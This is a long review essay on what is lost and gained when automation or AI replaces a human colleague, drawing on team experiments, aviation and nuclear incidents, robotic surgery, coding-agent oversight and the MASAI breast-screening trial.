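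Graffius objects that the AI was a single small model with a fixed persona, that only three men took part in the AI teams, and that those teams had two humans where the others had three. The last objection is the most important, because two students form only one pair who can respond to each other, instead of three. To find out whether the AI lowered the students' sense of belonging, the laboratory would have needed teams of two students without an AI.

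An employer who replaces a colleague with an AI both adds an AI and removes a person, so these experiments make the right comparison for that decision, even if they don't show which change does the harm. They are much less informative for an employer who wants to add an AI to an existing team.

An earlier and larger experiment from the same laboratory did not find the same harm. *Read the Room or Lead the Room* (Choi, Samadi and colleagues, 2025) compared 37 teams of two students and an AI with 37 teams of three students. The teams had 20 minutes to rank 15 items by how useful they would be after a crash landing. Students in the two kinds of team did not differ significantly in how responsive they were, and those working with the AI used more social language. They may have been addressing some of it to the AI.

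The two experiments used different models and different tasks, and a moral argument may depend more on people answering each other than a ranking exercise does. The drop in responsiveness therefore needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

The findings are more consistent on how the AI behaves in conversation. In the ranking task, its messages averaged about 31 words, compared with eight or nine for the students' messages, although its instructions called for short replies. It used the language of leadership and kept repeating the same points. *Measuring Inclusion in Interaction* (2026) found that word counts were more uneven in teams with an AI. The AI frequently endorsed what the students said, but they rarely endorsed its contributions and often seemed to accept them without much discussion. That is a bad sign for cross-checking, since people usually question a colleague's proposal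 before accepting it.

A capable AI may also change who seems to be in charge. Participants in *The New Social Image* often saw a very competent, proactive AI teammate as boss-like and felt that it diminished the human team leader. When the AI was proactive but incompetent, they saw it as a subordinate who needed constant correction. Working with either kind of AI in place of a planner would be uncomfortable.

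The AI can even influence conversations it takes no part in. Riedl, Savage and Zvelebilova (2024), in *Cognitive Spillover in Human-AI Teams*, had people answer customer complaints with the help of a ChatGPT assistant set to be either empathic or formal. Each participant then discussed the work face to face with another person, and the AI's vocabulary turned up in these conversations more often than the shared task could explain. In a second experiment, with teams of three or four and a voice assistant, the AI also influenced the words people used with each other and what they paid attention to, even when they reported little trust in it. This isn't necessarily harmful, because teams coordinate more easily when they share a vocabulary.

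### Five weeks with the same AI

Most of these experiments lasted less than an hour, and people may feel differently about a machine they have worked with for a month. In *Out of sync*, Nixon, Choi and colleagues (2026) followed 17 student teams who worked with the same AI teammate in weekly sessions of about ten minutes over five weeks. In nine teams, the AI questioned ideas when people agreed too quickly. In the other eight, it encouraged quiet members and acknowledged overlooked contributions, but it was not allowed to propose solutions.

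Students rated the encouraging AI as less helpful in every session, and some called it an "annoying cheerleader" or a "yes-man". Yet the teams that worked with it rated their own collaboration lower than the other teams did at first and higher by the end, so a single-session study would have reached the opposite conclusion.

The encouragement may not have caused the improvement. The teams that found the AI least helpful also improved most in collaboration (a correlation of 0.64), so they may have bonded over their irritation with it. Nixon and colleagues say they can't rule this out with only 17 teams. They also changed the AI's instructions after the first session and excluded a later session because of a technical fault. Since every team had an AI, the experiment can't show whether students would have collaborated better with another person.

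The students' replies to the AI contained less agreement, less social language and fewer exclamation marks than their replies to human teammates. Designing a machine to encourage ordinary talk may not produce more of it, which matters if such talk helps make a shift bearable.

### One person with an AI against two people

The best evidence that AI can make up for a missing colleague comes from an experiment at the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble. In *The Cybernetic Teammate*, Fabrizio Dell'Acqua and his colleagues gave 791 of the company's professionals real product innovation problems. They randomly assigned people to work alone or with another professional, and with or without AI. Unlike Ju and Aral's experiment, this one included people working alone without AI.

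People working alone with AI matched the performance of pairs without it, and those who used AI reported more positive emotions. Warwick Business School's *AI-Team*, an article based on the study, argues that AI can fill roles normally held by human colleagues and that companies may have to rethink how they build teams. It also says AI breaks down barriers between professional specialisms, which is one reason to work with colleagues from other departments.

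*The Cybernetic Teammate* is a more convincing test of short creative work than most of the experiments above, because the participants were professionals doing their own kind of work and the design separates the effect of a colleague from the effect of the AI. It is less convincing about what people lose when a colleague leaves permanently. A pleasant session with an interesting new tool is different from a working relationship, and may do little to meet the need that self-determination theory calls relatedness. The paper itself lists the enjoyment of connecting with others among people's motivations for working, but a one-day workshop cannot show how much they miss that after a year.

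The task may explain more of the disagreement between these studies than the AI does:

| Study | Place the machine took | Task | Result compared with an all-human team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooke's group | One of three | Photographing targets from a simulated drone | About equal overall, less efficient |
| Dell'Acqua and colleagues | One of two | Collecting ingredients in a shared game | Worse, mainly at first and for less skilled teams |
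| Qin and colleagues | One of three | Steering a spacecraft together | Worse on the harder rings |
| Ju and Aral | One of two | Making ads | Fewer per team, more per person |
| *The Cybernetic Teammate* | One of two | Developing product ideas | About equal |

In the game and spacecraft tasks, each player's moves depended on what the others were doing at that moment, and the human-AI teams did worse, even though the "machine" was highly skilled. In the office tasks, one person could take the AI's draft, change it and move on, and the AI did much of a colleague's work. Air traffic control involves both kinds of work. A planner's list of arrivals resembles a draft, while taking over phone calls when a colleague sounds strained resembles the game.

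The table cannot settle this because the two groups of studies also used different kinds of machine. The office tasks used a language model, which is good at writing, while the game-playing machine could not talk. An experiment that gave the same AI both kinds of task would be more informative.

### Whether a second person catches the errors

All of these comparisons measure how much a team produces or how its members feel. In safety-critical work, the usual argument for a second person is that they catch mistakes. Kathleen Mosier and her colleagues tested this in 2001 with professional pilots in a flight simulator.

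Mosier and colleagues studied automation bias, the habit of relying on a computer's cue instead of checking other information. Pilots with this bias miss a problem because the computer did not flag it, or follow the computer's advice although other instruments contradict it. Earlier experiments had found both errors in pilots flying alone, and Mosier's two-pilot crews also made them. Training the crews about the bias didn't help, and neither did display prompts to verify the computer's cues. After a false warning of an engine fire, some crews remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared.

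A second pilot might add so little because the benefit depends on how independently the two pilots check, and two people reading the same screen are not very independent. If each pilot misses a given fault 30 per cent of the time and their misses are independent, both will miss it only 9 per cent of the time (0.3 × 0.3). But if both rely on the same alert and it fails, they will tend to miss the fault together, and the crew could miss it close to 30 per cent of the time.

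The study covers only mistakes that start with the automation, so it doesn't show that second pilots miss errors in general. A second pilot is much better placed to notice a wrong altitude that the first has just typed in. The pilots were also in a simulator, where they had reason to expect trouble. Still, the result weakens the argument for keeping a second supervisor just to watch the same machine. It also doesn't support replacing that supervisor with software, unless the software uses different information.

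### One pilot in the cruise

Airlines may soon have to decide how much a second pilot in the cockpit contributes, because aircraft manufacturers have proposed that one pilot fly the cruise alone, with the help of automation, while the other sleeps. The industry calls this extended minimum-crew operations. Both pilots would still handle take-off and landing. Some hope it will lead to airliners with a single pilot for the whole flight.

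The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) asked whether the one-pilot cruise could be as safe as present practice, in which both pilots fly the aircraft together except during occasional controlled rest. A consortium led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre carried out the study. According to EASA, it aimed to build a framework for assessing the risks and to investigate the main hazards and ways to reduce them.

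EASA reported in June 2025 that, with current cockpits and within the limits of the research, an equivalent level of safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated". AFM's *European Regulator Rules Out Single-Pilot Airline Operations Amid Safety Concerns* (2025) lists the risks that today's technology could not adequately reduce: pilot incapacitation, fatigue, drowsiness and the absence of cross-checking.

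Three of those four risks concern whether the pilot at the controls is awake and well, and Mosier's result has no bearing on them. If a lone pilot nods off, nobody is there to notice. Attention can also wander on a long, quiet cruise, and a lone pilot has nobody to talk to, whereas the participants in the four-hour drone experiment had two other people. A sleeping colleague is a weaker safeguard than one who is awake, because someone who has just woken up has not been following the flight and needs time to work out what is happening.

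AFM's headline overstates the finding. EASA found that nobody can yet show that flying with one pilot in the cruise is equally safe, not that it is dangerous. The phrase about current cockpits leaves open the possibility of such flights later, and AINonline's *EASA pauses its single pilot operations research* (2025) reports that the agency wants more research and new technology before it can recommend going ahead. The pilots' association quoted by FLYER magazine considered the idea stalled "for the time being at least". EASA's research page says the agency expects any such operation to be at least as safe as today's, with measures such as an advanced cockpit that reduces the pilot's workload.

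Manufacturers are still proposing the one-pilot cruise and some airlines back it, according to *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*, an International Transport Workers' Federation press release of 6 December 2026. The federation is joining a campaign by pilots' unions to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck of every passenger aircraft, and is bringing in cabin crew, ground staff, engineers and air traffic controllers. It is a campaigning body whose members' jobs are at stake, and the release contains testimony but no new safety data.

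Jason Ambrosi, president of the Air Line Pilots Association, argues in the release that a second pilot can catch the first one's mistakes, share the work in an emergency and fly the aircraft if the first pilot collapses. Mosier's findings on crews give some reason to doubt the first benefit when the error comes from the automation, but not the other two. A manufacturer would have to provide those two by some better means than a colleague who is asleep.

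## Studies of workplaces after automation

Most of the team experiments lasted an hour or so, and the longest ran for five weeks. Employees work with a new machine for years, long enough to form habits around it, lose skills and find ways to avoid the parts they dislike. Researchers can observe some of this in workplaces, but they can't control the conditions there. New equipment usually arrives along with changes in staffing, rules and layout, which makes its effects hard to isolate.

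### Miners on the longwall

In 1951 Eric Trist, a social scientist at the Tavistock Institute in London, and Ken Bamforth, a former miner, published the first careful account of how new machinery can break up a working team. *Sociotechnical Systems*, a guide to their article from the podcast Talking About Organizations, describes the change. Small teams had dug coal by hand from short faces, working close together and doing every task themselves. Under the mechanised longwall method, the men worked in three shifts, spread out along a very long face, and no team saw the whole job. Managers couldn't observe the whole operation either, so they added intermediate layers of staff. The method was more efficient, but morale fell, and the miners fought and blamed one another.

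*The evolution of socio-technical systems* (Trist, 1981) later explained how the research came about. The National Coal Board ran the newly nationalised industry, and miners did not welcome researchers who came with its backing. But Bamforth had worked in a South Yorkshire pit, and when he revisited it he found that the men on a new seam had organised themselves into fairly independent groups that swapped jobs and shifts and needed little supervision. Bamforth introduced Trist, and the local managers and union let them study the seam. Trist saw cooperation, few accidents, low absence and high output there, while the rest of the pit had the industry's usual troubles. The men told him they had based the arrangement on practices from before mechanisation.

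Trist concluded that machinery does not determine how people must organise around it. He was not a neutral observer, since he was studying the seam to spread its methods to other mines. His group later compared two teams of 41 men. The conventional team was divided into groups that each kept to one task. In the "composite" team, the men had several skills, exchanged tasks and shifts, and shared their pay equally.

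| | Conventional team | Composite team |
|---|---|---|
| Separate task groups | 14 | 1 |
| Main tasks per man, on average | 1.0 | 3.6 |
| Index of output | 78 | 95 |
| Shifts that fell behind the work cycle | 69% | 5% |
| Absence for all reasons | 20.0% | 8.2% |
| Absence due to accidents | 6.8% | 3.2% |

These differences are large, but they come from only two teams. Men willing to share their pay equally may also have got on better to begin with.

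Historians disagree about whether new machinery ended the autonomy of miners' groups. Allsop and Wray's *The Rise and Fall of Autonomous Group Working in the British Coal Mining Industry* argues that the groups kept their autonomy through new technologies and changes in how managers paid them, and lost it under full automation, which included surveillance systems that made the work visible. If this is right, who can watch the workers matters as well as what the machine does. Planning software that logs every approval would make the radar controller's work visible in much the same way.

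Longwall miners still worked with their hands rather than supervising a machine, so their case is evidence about losing team exchange while keeping active control. It doesn't show how watching an automatic process affects people.

### Quieter cockpits

Airlines allow an easier comparison because they fly aircraft with different levels of automation at the same time. In a field study for NASA, published in 1989, the human factors researcher Earl Wiener gathered the opinions and experiences of pilots who flew the Boeing 757, then one of the most automated airliners. They were generally enthusiastic about the aircraft but had mixed feelings about how its automation affected their workload and the coordination between the two pilots.

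In the same year, Costley and colleagues reported observations from flights on aircraft with different amounts of automation. Crews talked less on the more automated aircraft. Each pilot may have been able to read from a display what the other used to announce, in which case little is lost, or the pilots may have checked each other less. Counting remarks can't show which explanation is right, although in the laboratory, drone crews who volunteered more information did better.

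The aircraft also differed in more than their automation. Newer aircraft may fly longer routes, with more quiet hours in cruise, and their pilots may have had different training. Only a simulator, such as the one Bowers and colleagues used in 1995 to compare automated and manual flight, can keep the route and the crew's experience the same.

### Repetitive traffic

In *Monotony in Air Traffic Control*, Straussberger (2006) studied controllers in a simulator and at work for the European air traffic organisation EUROCONTROL. She used "monotony" only for a person's state of low bodily activation, tiredness, boredom and uneven performance, and described the traffic itself as uneventful or repetitive. This avoids the common mistake of calling a task monotonous and then treating that as evidence that the people doing it are bored.

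For the field study, she followed ten controllers at a European control centre through 90-minute work periods. She used traffic statistics and shift managers' ratings to choose periods when the work was high or low in repetition and traffic was heavy or light. She measured the controllers' heart rate, gave them questionnaires, and judged their performance from ratings of their behaviour.

When the traffic was repetitive, the controllers felt more bored, less motivated and less attentive, and found it harder to concentrate. They also felt less strain and rated their workload lower. Some of these effects were stronger in light traffic. An employer who monitored only workload would therefore have judged the repetitive periods to be better. The lower workload ratings are the opposite of what people report in laboratory vigilance tasks. Straussberger found no sign that the controllers were stressed,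 which fits Thackray's earlier conclusion that monotony alone does not cause stress.

In her main simulator experiment, 24 controllers each worked through two 45-minute scenarios. Repetitive traffic again produced more monotony, most clearly when traffic was light in the first scenario. By the second scenario, growing fatigue obscured the effect. Controllers in a state of monotony also took longer to resolve a conflict in an unexpected situation, but this was only a tendency.

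In the simulator, Straussberger's combined indicator of monotony, which included heart rate, rose with repetitive traffic. The indicator also rose at the control centre, but physiological measures averaged over a work period did not show the effect. Straussberger attributes this to what controllers did to stay active. Working controllers are probably better at this than volunteers in a simulator, since they have done it on many quiet shifts. A heart monitor could therefore miss a controller's boredom because she is successfully fighting it.

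Straussberger varied the traffic but not the automation, so all of these controllers were in active control. Monotony can therefore arise without a machine taking over the work. Dirk Schaefer, who oversaw the project at EUROCONTROL, wrote in the foreword that future automation could make monotony worse, but Straussberger's experiments did not test that.

### The surgeon across the room

A surgical robot automates very little. The surgeon still actively controls the instruments, but from a console away from the patient, which changes her relationship with the team. Robotic surgery is therefore useful for studying changes in teamwork separately from the effects of giving up active control.

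Sergeeva, Faraj and Huysman (2020) carried out a 25-month field study of the da Vinci surgical robot. Surgeons gained dexterity and a better view of the operation, but lost much of their sense of touch and some of their awareness of what was happening around the table. Team members adapted by moving to different places in the room, redistributing tasks and learning to sense things for the surgeon that she could no longer sense herself. Over time their roles also changed, with new specialisms and shifts in status. A short experiment on the same team would probably have recorded only the initial awkwardness.

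Trainees fared worse in the adaptation. In 2019 Matthew Beane reported a two-year study comparing robotic and traditional surgery at five sites, along with interviews about surgical training at 13 leading American teaching hospitals. In open surgery, trainees learned as the profession intends, by doing more and more of the operation beside an experienced surgeon. In robotic surgery they had much less to do, because the surgeon at the console needs less help, and many were left with something like passive monitoring.

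Only a minority of trainees became competent, and they did so by bending the norms of training. They specialised in robotic technique early and got less general training, rehearsed away from real operations, and operated near the limits of their ability with little expert oversight. Beane called this "shadow learning". A survey of hospital managers would probably have missed it, because the official training programme looked unchanged.

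The surgical trainees Beane studied faced much the same problem as new controllers would after the planner's position was removed. The comparison has limits, because planning is easier to practise in a simulator than surgery is.

### Developers and their coding tools

Software developers leave a detailed record of their work, which lets researchers study far more people than they could follow in person. Hoffmann and colleagues (2024) used two years of these records to study GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as the developer types. GitHub, which hosts software projects, gave free access to open-source developers who met a threshold, so the researchers could compare people just above it with people just below it, who were probably very similar.

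Developers with access to the tool spent more of their effort writing code and less on managing projects, partly because they worked more on their own. This is better evidence of cause than most workplace studies provide, because a rule determined who got the tool, not the developers' choice alone. The evidence applies most directly to developers near the rule's threshold, and the public record doesn't include conversations held elsewhere. Less collaboration may also have been a relief. A developer who no longer has to ask a busy stranger for help hasn't clearly lost anything, but the stranger may have lost a chance to teach, and the project may have lost a second look at the code.

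Developers using Copilot still wrote the program themselves, but with newer agents they hand over whole tasks, so it matters how well they check the results. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular users of AI about this and then ran a laboratory experiment. Their results don't document work in an office, but they show what a workplace record of "checking" might conceal.

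The interviewees, eight students and four professionals, said they checked less when a task seemed unimportant, when they were rushed or when the AI had been doing well. One scrolled through YouTube while the agent ran. Another approved whatever it did as long as the end result worked. Some knew they weren't checking, while others realised only when something went wrong, such as the AI citing an article that did not exist.

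In the experiment, 36 people who knew some Python each completed six short programming tasks with an agent whose output the researchers controlled. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had an obvious fault that made the automatic checks fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, meaning that it was wrong but passed the checks. The instructions warned participants that the checks covered only basic functions. One program with a silent defect added up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed the defect at once, because the balance should have been zero.

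Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 tasks that had silent defects and usable results. Laziness explains little of the remaining failures, because participants made some check beyond the compulsory one in 65 of the tasks. In 23 cases the extra check was too general to help, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to look over its own code. In another five, participants tested for a plausible problem that wasn't there. In five more, they produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it, and in four they recognised the defect but failed to repair it.

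Participants' confidence was a poor indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. In 34 of the 43 tasks where they left it in place, they rated their confidence that the code met the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Experience with AI agents didn't help participants fix the defects, but skill in Python did. Advanced programmers fixed 57 per cent of the silent defects and beginners 17 per cent, though there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners.

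The results on repeated use are more tentative. When a silent defect came straight after an obvious failure, participants fixed it in 12 of 24 cases. When one correct task came in between, they fixed it in 1 of 11. The drop would fit the interviewees' accounts of relaxing after a success, but the second figure comes from six people. Participants also improved from 28 per cent in the first three tasks to 51 per cent in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had done. One of them said that the poor result made him suspect a trap. Developers at work rarely get such prompt feedback, so the improvement probably reflects the experiment more than practice.

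Participants who fixed the defects took almost twice as long as those who did not (10.8 minutes versus 5.8) and spent a larger share of that time not typing. An employer who measured oversight by counting clicks and messages could easily rank the careful reviewers last.

### One radiologist instead of two

The strongest evidence that a machine can replace a colleague without harm comes from breast screening in Sweden, where two radiologists normally read every mammogram. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial randomly assigned nearly 106,000 women at four sites in the national screening programme to either this double reading or reading with AI support (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening*).

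The software gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read each examination that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10, which made up 7.2 per cent of the total. The software also marked suspicious areas in examinations that scored 8 to 10. Before each session, the 16 radiologists rolled a dice to decide which group's images they would read, and they knew which group it was.

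*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2026) reported the final results. The main outcome was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that doctors diagnose after a clear screening, before the next round or within two years, including those the readers missed.

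| | AI support | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Women in the analysis | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI support, radiologists did 44 per cent less reading and found 29 per cent more cancers, and false alarms hardly increased. The figures in the last row can be calculated from the others. Screening found 338 of 420 cancers (338 + 82) with AI support and 262 of 355 without it.

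Interval cancers fell by 12 per cent. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as fewer missed cancers, but the difference was not statistically significant and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.41). The trial did establish that AI support was no worse, within a margin of 20 per cent that the researchers had set in advance.

Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years, so most of the additional cancers would not have appeared in that time. Some would presumably have been found at a later screening, when they might have been harder to treat, while others might never have caused trouble. The results from Hernström and colleagues are somewhat reassuring on the second possibility, because most of the extra cancers were invasive and there was no increase in the lowest-risk kind of early tumour.

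Results from routine screening elsewhere are similar. According to the review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*, detection in Denmark's national programme rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per thousand screenings with AI, and reading workload fell by a third. In a German study of more than 460,000 women, detection was 6.7 per thousand with AI and 5.7 without. Neither study assigned women at random, so both are weaker evidence than their size suggests.

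One reason this went so much better than Bainbridge's argument would predict is that radiologists kept doing the work. They read each image themselves before turning on the software's marks, so they were never just approving a finished decision. They also often overruled the software. It flagged about 1 per cent of examinations as extremely high risk, and radiologists were told to recall those women unless the finding was obviously false, but they recalled only 38.9 per cent of them.

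The risk scores probably helped too. Cancer is present in well under 1 per cent of these examinations, and people watching for rare signals become reluctant to report them. Hernström and colleagues deliberately showed readers the scores to make them more cautious about recalling women at low risk and quicker to suspect cancer in those at high risk, which in signal detection terms means shifting the reader's criterion to suit the case.

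Finally, the software analysed the image independently, unlike a second pilot who relies on the same alert as the first. It can therefore detect a tumour that a tired radiologist has missed. For this kind of cross-check, a machine that analyses the evidence independently may be better than a second person.

The trial measured outcomes for patients and provides very little information about exchange between radiologists, except for the number of consensus meetings, where two radiologists reassess a difficult case together. There were 2,023 of these meetings with AI support and 1,958 without, so this form of discussion continued. Nobody recorded what the radiologists said in the meetings, what they learned from one another's readings, or whether sessions with the software were duller or lonelier.

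The trial also could not show what happens to skill. Fourteen of the sixteen radiologists had more than five years' experience of screening, nearly all of it presumably gained without AI. A new radiologist who reads half as many images, with software pointing to the suspicious areas, will learn differently. Trust may also change. Cancer detection was 20 per cent higher with AI among the first 80,000 women and 29 per cent higher in the whole trial, and the researchers suggest that radiologists may have become used to the software and come to trust it more. Greater trust would have helped here, but it can also lead to automation complacency.

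### Habits and causes

MASAI's results can be attributed to the new way of reading mammograms because women were randomly assigned to it. Most of the other workplace studies lack random assignment. When longwall mining arrived, the machinery, shifts, group sizes and layers of management all changed, so Trist and Bamforth could not say how much harm each change did. The surgical robot moved the surgeon across the room and also reduced the need for a trainee's help. If a hospital bought the robot and cut its nursing staff in the same year, an observer would struggle to tell which change made the team quieter.

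Observation is better than experiment at finding things that nobody thought to measure. Beane could see trainees learning outside the rules because he spent two years among them. An experimenter who fixes the level of automation would not see anything like Bainbridge's night-shift operators. Such workarounds matter because they change what the automation does in practice, and people seldom report them to managers who might object. An experiment that lasts an afternoon also misses slow changes, such as the shifts in status that followed the introduction of the surgical robot.

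Researchers can sometimes get both kinds of evidence by observing workplaces that adopt the same system at different times. Breast screening offers that opportunity now. Lund University reports that many Swedish regions have begun to introduce AI support and expects more to follow. Researchers could observe the reading rooms of early and late adopters to find out whether radiologists still discuss cases when the rules don't require it, and whether new radiologists learn to read a mammogram unaided.

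## Accidents in which a supervisor was not watching

Accident investigators often have records of what the supervisor was doing at the critical moment, which most workplace researchers lack. Cameras, phone records and flight recorders can show where people looked and what they touched. But investigators see only the cases in which something went wrong.

### The test car in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a car that Uber was testing in Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates such accidents without assigning legal blame, describes the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

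Uber had fitted a Volvo with a system that did all the driving on a mapped 11-mile loop. The person in the driver's seat, the vehicle operator, had to watch both the road and the system, with her hands hovering above the wheel and her foot above the brake. She also had to take over to avoid a collision and note unusual events on a tablet. The last six seconds went as follows:

| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
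|---|---|---|
| 6 | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman but classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Switches between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other" | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and suppresses braking for one second | Looking down |
| About 1 | Still suppressing braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Has not yet taken over |
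| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel |

Each time the system changed its classification, it discarded the record of where the woman had been, so it did not detect that she was crossing until too late. Uber had added the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. Uber relied on the operator to act during the delay, but the system did not alert her when it began. Uber had also disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. When Volvo simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements, its braking avoided her in 17 and cut the impact speed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three.

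The operator's phone was streaming a television show for the whole trip. She spent 34 per cent of the time that the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times. On the same road during the previous loop, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds without a break. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its data showed that she had not touched it for 19 minutes. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the woman and respond.

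### From two people to one

Until autumn 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One watched the road while the other recorded events on a laptop from the passenger seat. When a tablet made recording easier, Uber gave both jobs to the person in the driver's seat, which allowed it to run more cars. Other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

Each car had a camera facing the operator, but Uber's managers seldom watched the videos, usually only after someone reported a problem. Between April 2017 and February 2018 they caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, retrained nine and dismissed nine. The true number of offenders may well have been higher. Uber also asked operators to report each other, which is harder when each car has only one operator. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had checked this operator's videos before the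 crash. She had received a reward for her performance in late 2017.

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency, all of which the NTSB attributed to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the pedestrian's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of automated vehicle testing.

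This operator had less hands-on control than an ordinary driver, spent long stretches watching and had no colleague beside her. The investigators treated these three changes very differently.

The investigators were most explicit about the removal of the second operator. They found that it gave the remaining operator more to do and took away a safeguard, because a colleague might have spotted the hazard or reminded her of her duties. The extra work did not visibly contribute to this crash, since she was not using the tablet. The missing safeguard may have mattered, but the statement of probable cause does not list the staffing change, and a colleague busy with a laptop might also have missed the pedestrian.

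The NTSB called the operator's distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency", based on research elsewhere that included Metzger and Parasuraman's simulator experiment with air traffic controllers. The evidence from Tempe is consistent with the loss of hands-on control contributing to her distraction, but cannot prove it. The operator put her phone in place before leaving the garage, so her attention did not simply drift, and people also look at phones while driving by hand. But she had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and few people would try to follow a television show for 39 minutes while steering.

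The investigators wrote least about the effects of watching for a long time. They ruled out fatigue, and none of their 19 findings mentions boredom. A vigilance decrement, the decline in attention during prolonged watching, would explain little here because the supervisor began looking away early in the trip.

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day and ended its Tempe operation in May. In December it resumed on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles an hour. It put two people back in each car, kept Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second delay. It also limited each person to four hours a shift in the driver's seat, and installed a camera that sounds a chime and alerts a manager when that person looks away for several seconds. These changes seem sensible, but Uber made them together, so no one can tell from the later record which of them helped.

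### Two pilots and two laptops

On 21 October 2009, Northwest Airlines flight 188 flew past its destination, Minneapolis. Both pilots were in the cockpit and said they had been awake. MPR News' *Pilots who overshot MSP airport were using laptops* (2009) put the distance at 150 miles, and FlightGlobal (2010) put it at more than 100.

NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* traces the trouble to a change of radio frequency. The first officer correctly read back the new frequency the controller gave him, but he probably dialled it without pressing the button that activates it. The captain was probably out of the cockpit on a toilet break, so no second pilot was there to notice the mistake.

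When the captain returned, the pilots began discussing a new system for requesting their work schedules, which both found confusing. They opened their laptops, against airline policy, and the first officer tutored the captain. The captain thought the conversation had lasted about 15 minutes, but the aircraft was out of radio contact for 77 minutes.

The automatic flight system reached the end of its programmed route and then held its heading. The airline's dispatchers sent text messages, and the cockpit displays showed at least nine messages about the aircraft's position. All of these were silent, and the pilots noticed none of them. They realised where they were when a flight attendant called to ask about their arrival.

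The NTSB gave the cause as the crew's failure to monitor the radio, the instruments and the flight's progress after becoming distracted. Having company was not enough to keep the pilots attentive, because their conversation distracted them both. The runner-up in the four-hour drone experiment also argued at length, but he kept turning back to his screen, which the Northwest pilots apparently did not. But the investigators thought the captain might have caught the radio mistake if he had been in his seat. A second pilot can be both a safeguard and a distraction on the same flight, which fits the mixed experimental evidence on crews.

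The investigators did not name automation as a cause, but if the pilots had been flying by hand, one of them would have had to keep watching the instruments.

Controllers on the ground were also slow to notice the loss of contact. Denver's controllers handed the flight from sector to sector electronically instead of on paper strips, and they had no standard way to record whether a crew had made contact. Two of them went off shift without telling their replacements that the flight had not checked in. Almost 30 minutes passed before anyone recognised that it was out of contact. They were used to brief radio silences, which could happen several times a shift. Software had taken over the routine part of the handover, and controllers no longer reliably told each other whether a crew had checked in.

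Delta, which had merged with Northwest, planned to add a sound to some of the dispatchers' messages. The NTSB recommended that controllers document radio contact so that the next controller knows about it, and that they begin emergency calls with the words "on guard", according to MPR News' *NTSB seeks better communications after overflown flight* (2010).

### A control room that slept

Unlike the Northwest pilots, who had never flown together, the operators at the Peach Bottom nuclear power station in Pennsylvania had months to form bad habits together. In March 1987 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) confirmed that control room operators had been sleeping on duty, and on 31 March it ordered the plant to shut down. Operators had also left the control room unattended at times, read material unrelated to the job and played video games, according to the NRC's *Proposed Enforcement Actions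 Against Philadelphia Electric Company*.

The sleeping had gone on for at least five months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear Plant Ordered Closed*. The Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* reported that at least twice, three of the four people responsible for running the plant were asleep at once. Many of the problems occurred on the overnight shift.

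Shift managers and the operations department knew about this. The NRC also had a warning in June 1985, when one of its inspectors saw a reactor operator at the control panel with his eyes closed and his head tilted back, apparently asleep. The NRC held a meeting about it and asked the company how it would prevent a repeat, but took no enforcement action.

Colleagues are a safeguard only if they object. At Peach Bottom, each person who slept on duty and each manager who allowed it made it easier for the next person to do the same. A fifth operator on such a shift might have made no difference.

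The NRC proposed fining the company $1.25 million, then the largest fine in its history. It also proposed fines of $500 to $1,000 for 33 of the plant's 36 licensed operators, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*. It had never fined individual operators before. In March 1989 it limited their work to 16 hours in any 24-hour period and 60 hours in any week. One reactor stayed shut until May 1989 and the other until December.

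The limits on hours suggest that tiredness was part of the problem. Night workers get sleepy in all kinds of jobs, so Peach Bottom is poor evidence that supervising automation puts people to sleep, though it is good evidence about how a team's standards slip.

### Patriot crews and the label on the screen

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence units shot down friendly aircraft in two incidents. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006) describe the first, drawing on the British Board of Inquiry. Two Royal Air Force Tornados were returning from a strike when a Patriot battery targeted one of them, after its system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar. Both crew members died, according to Small Wars Journal's *Algorithmic Fratricide* (2025).

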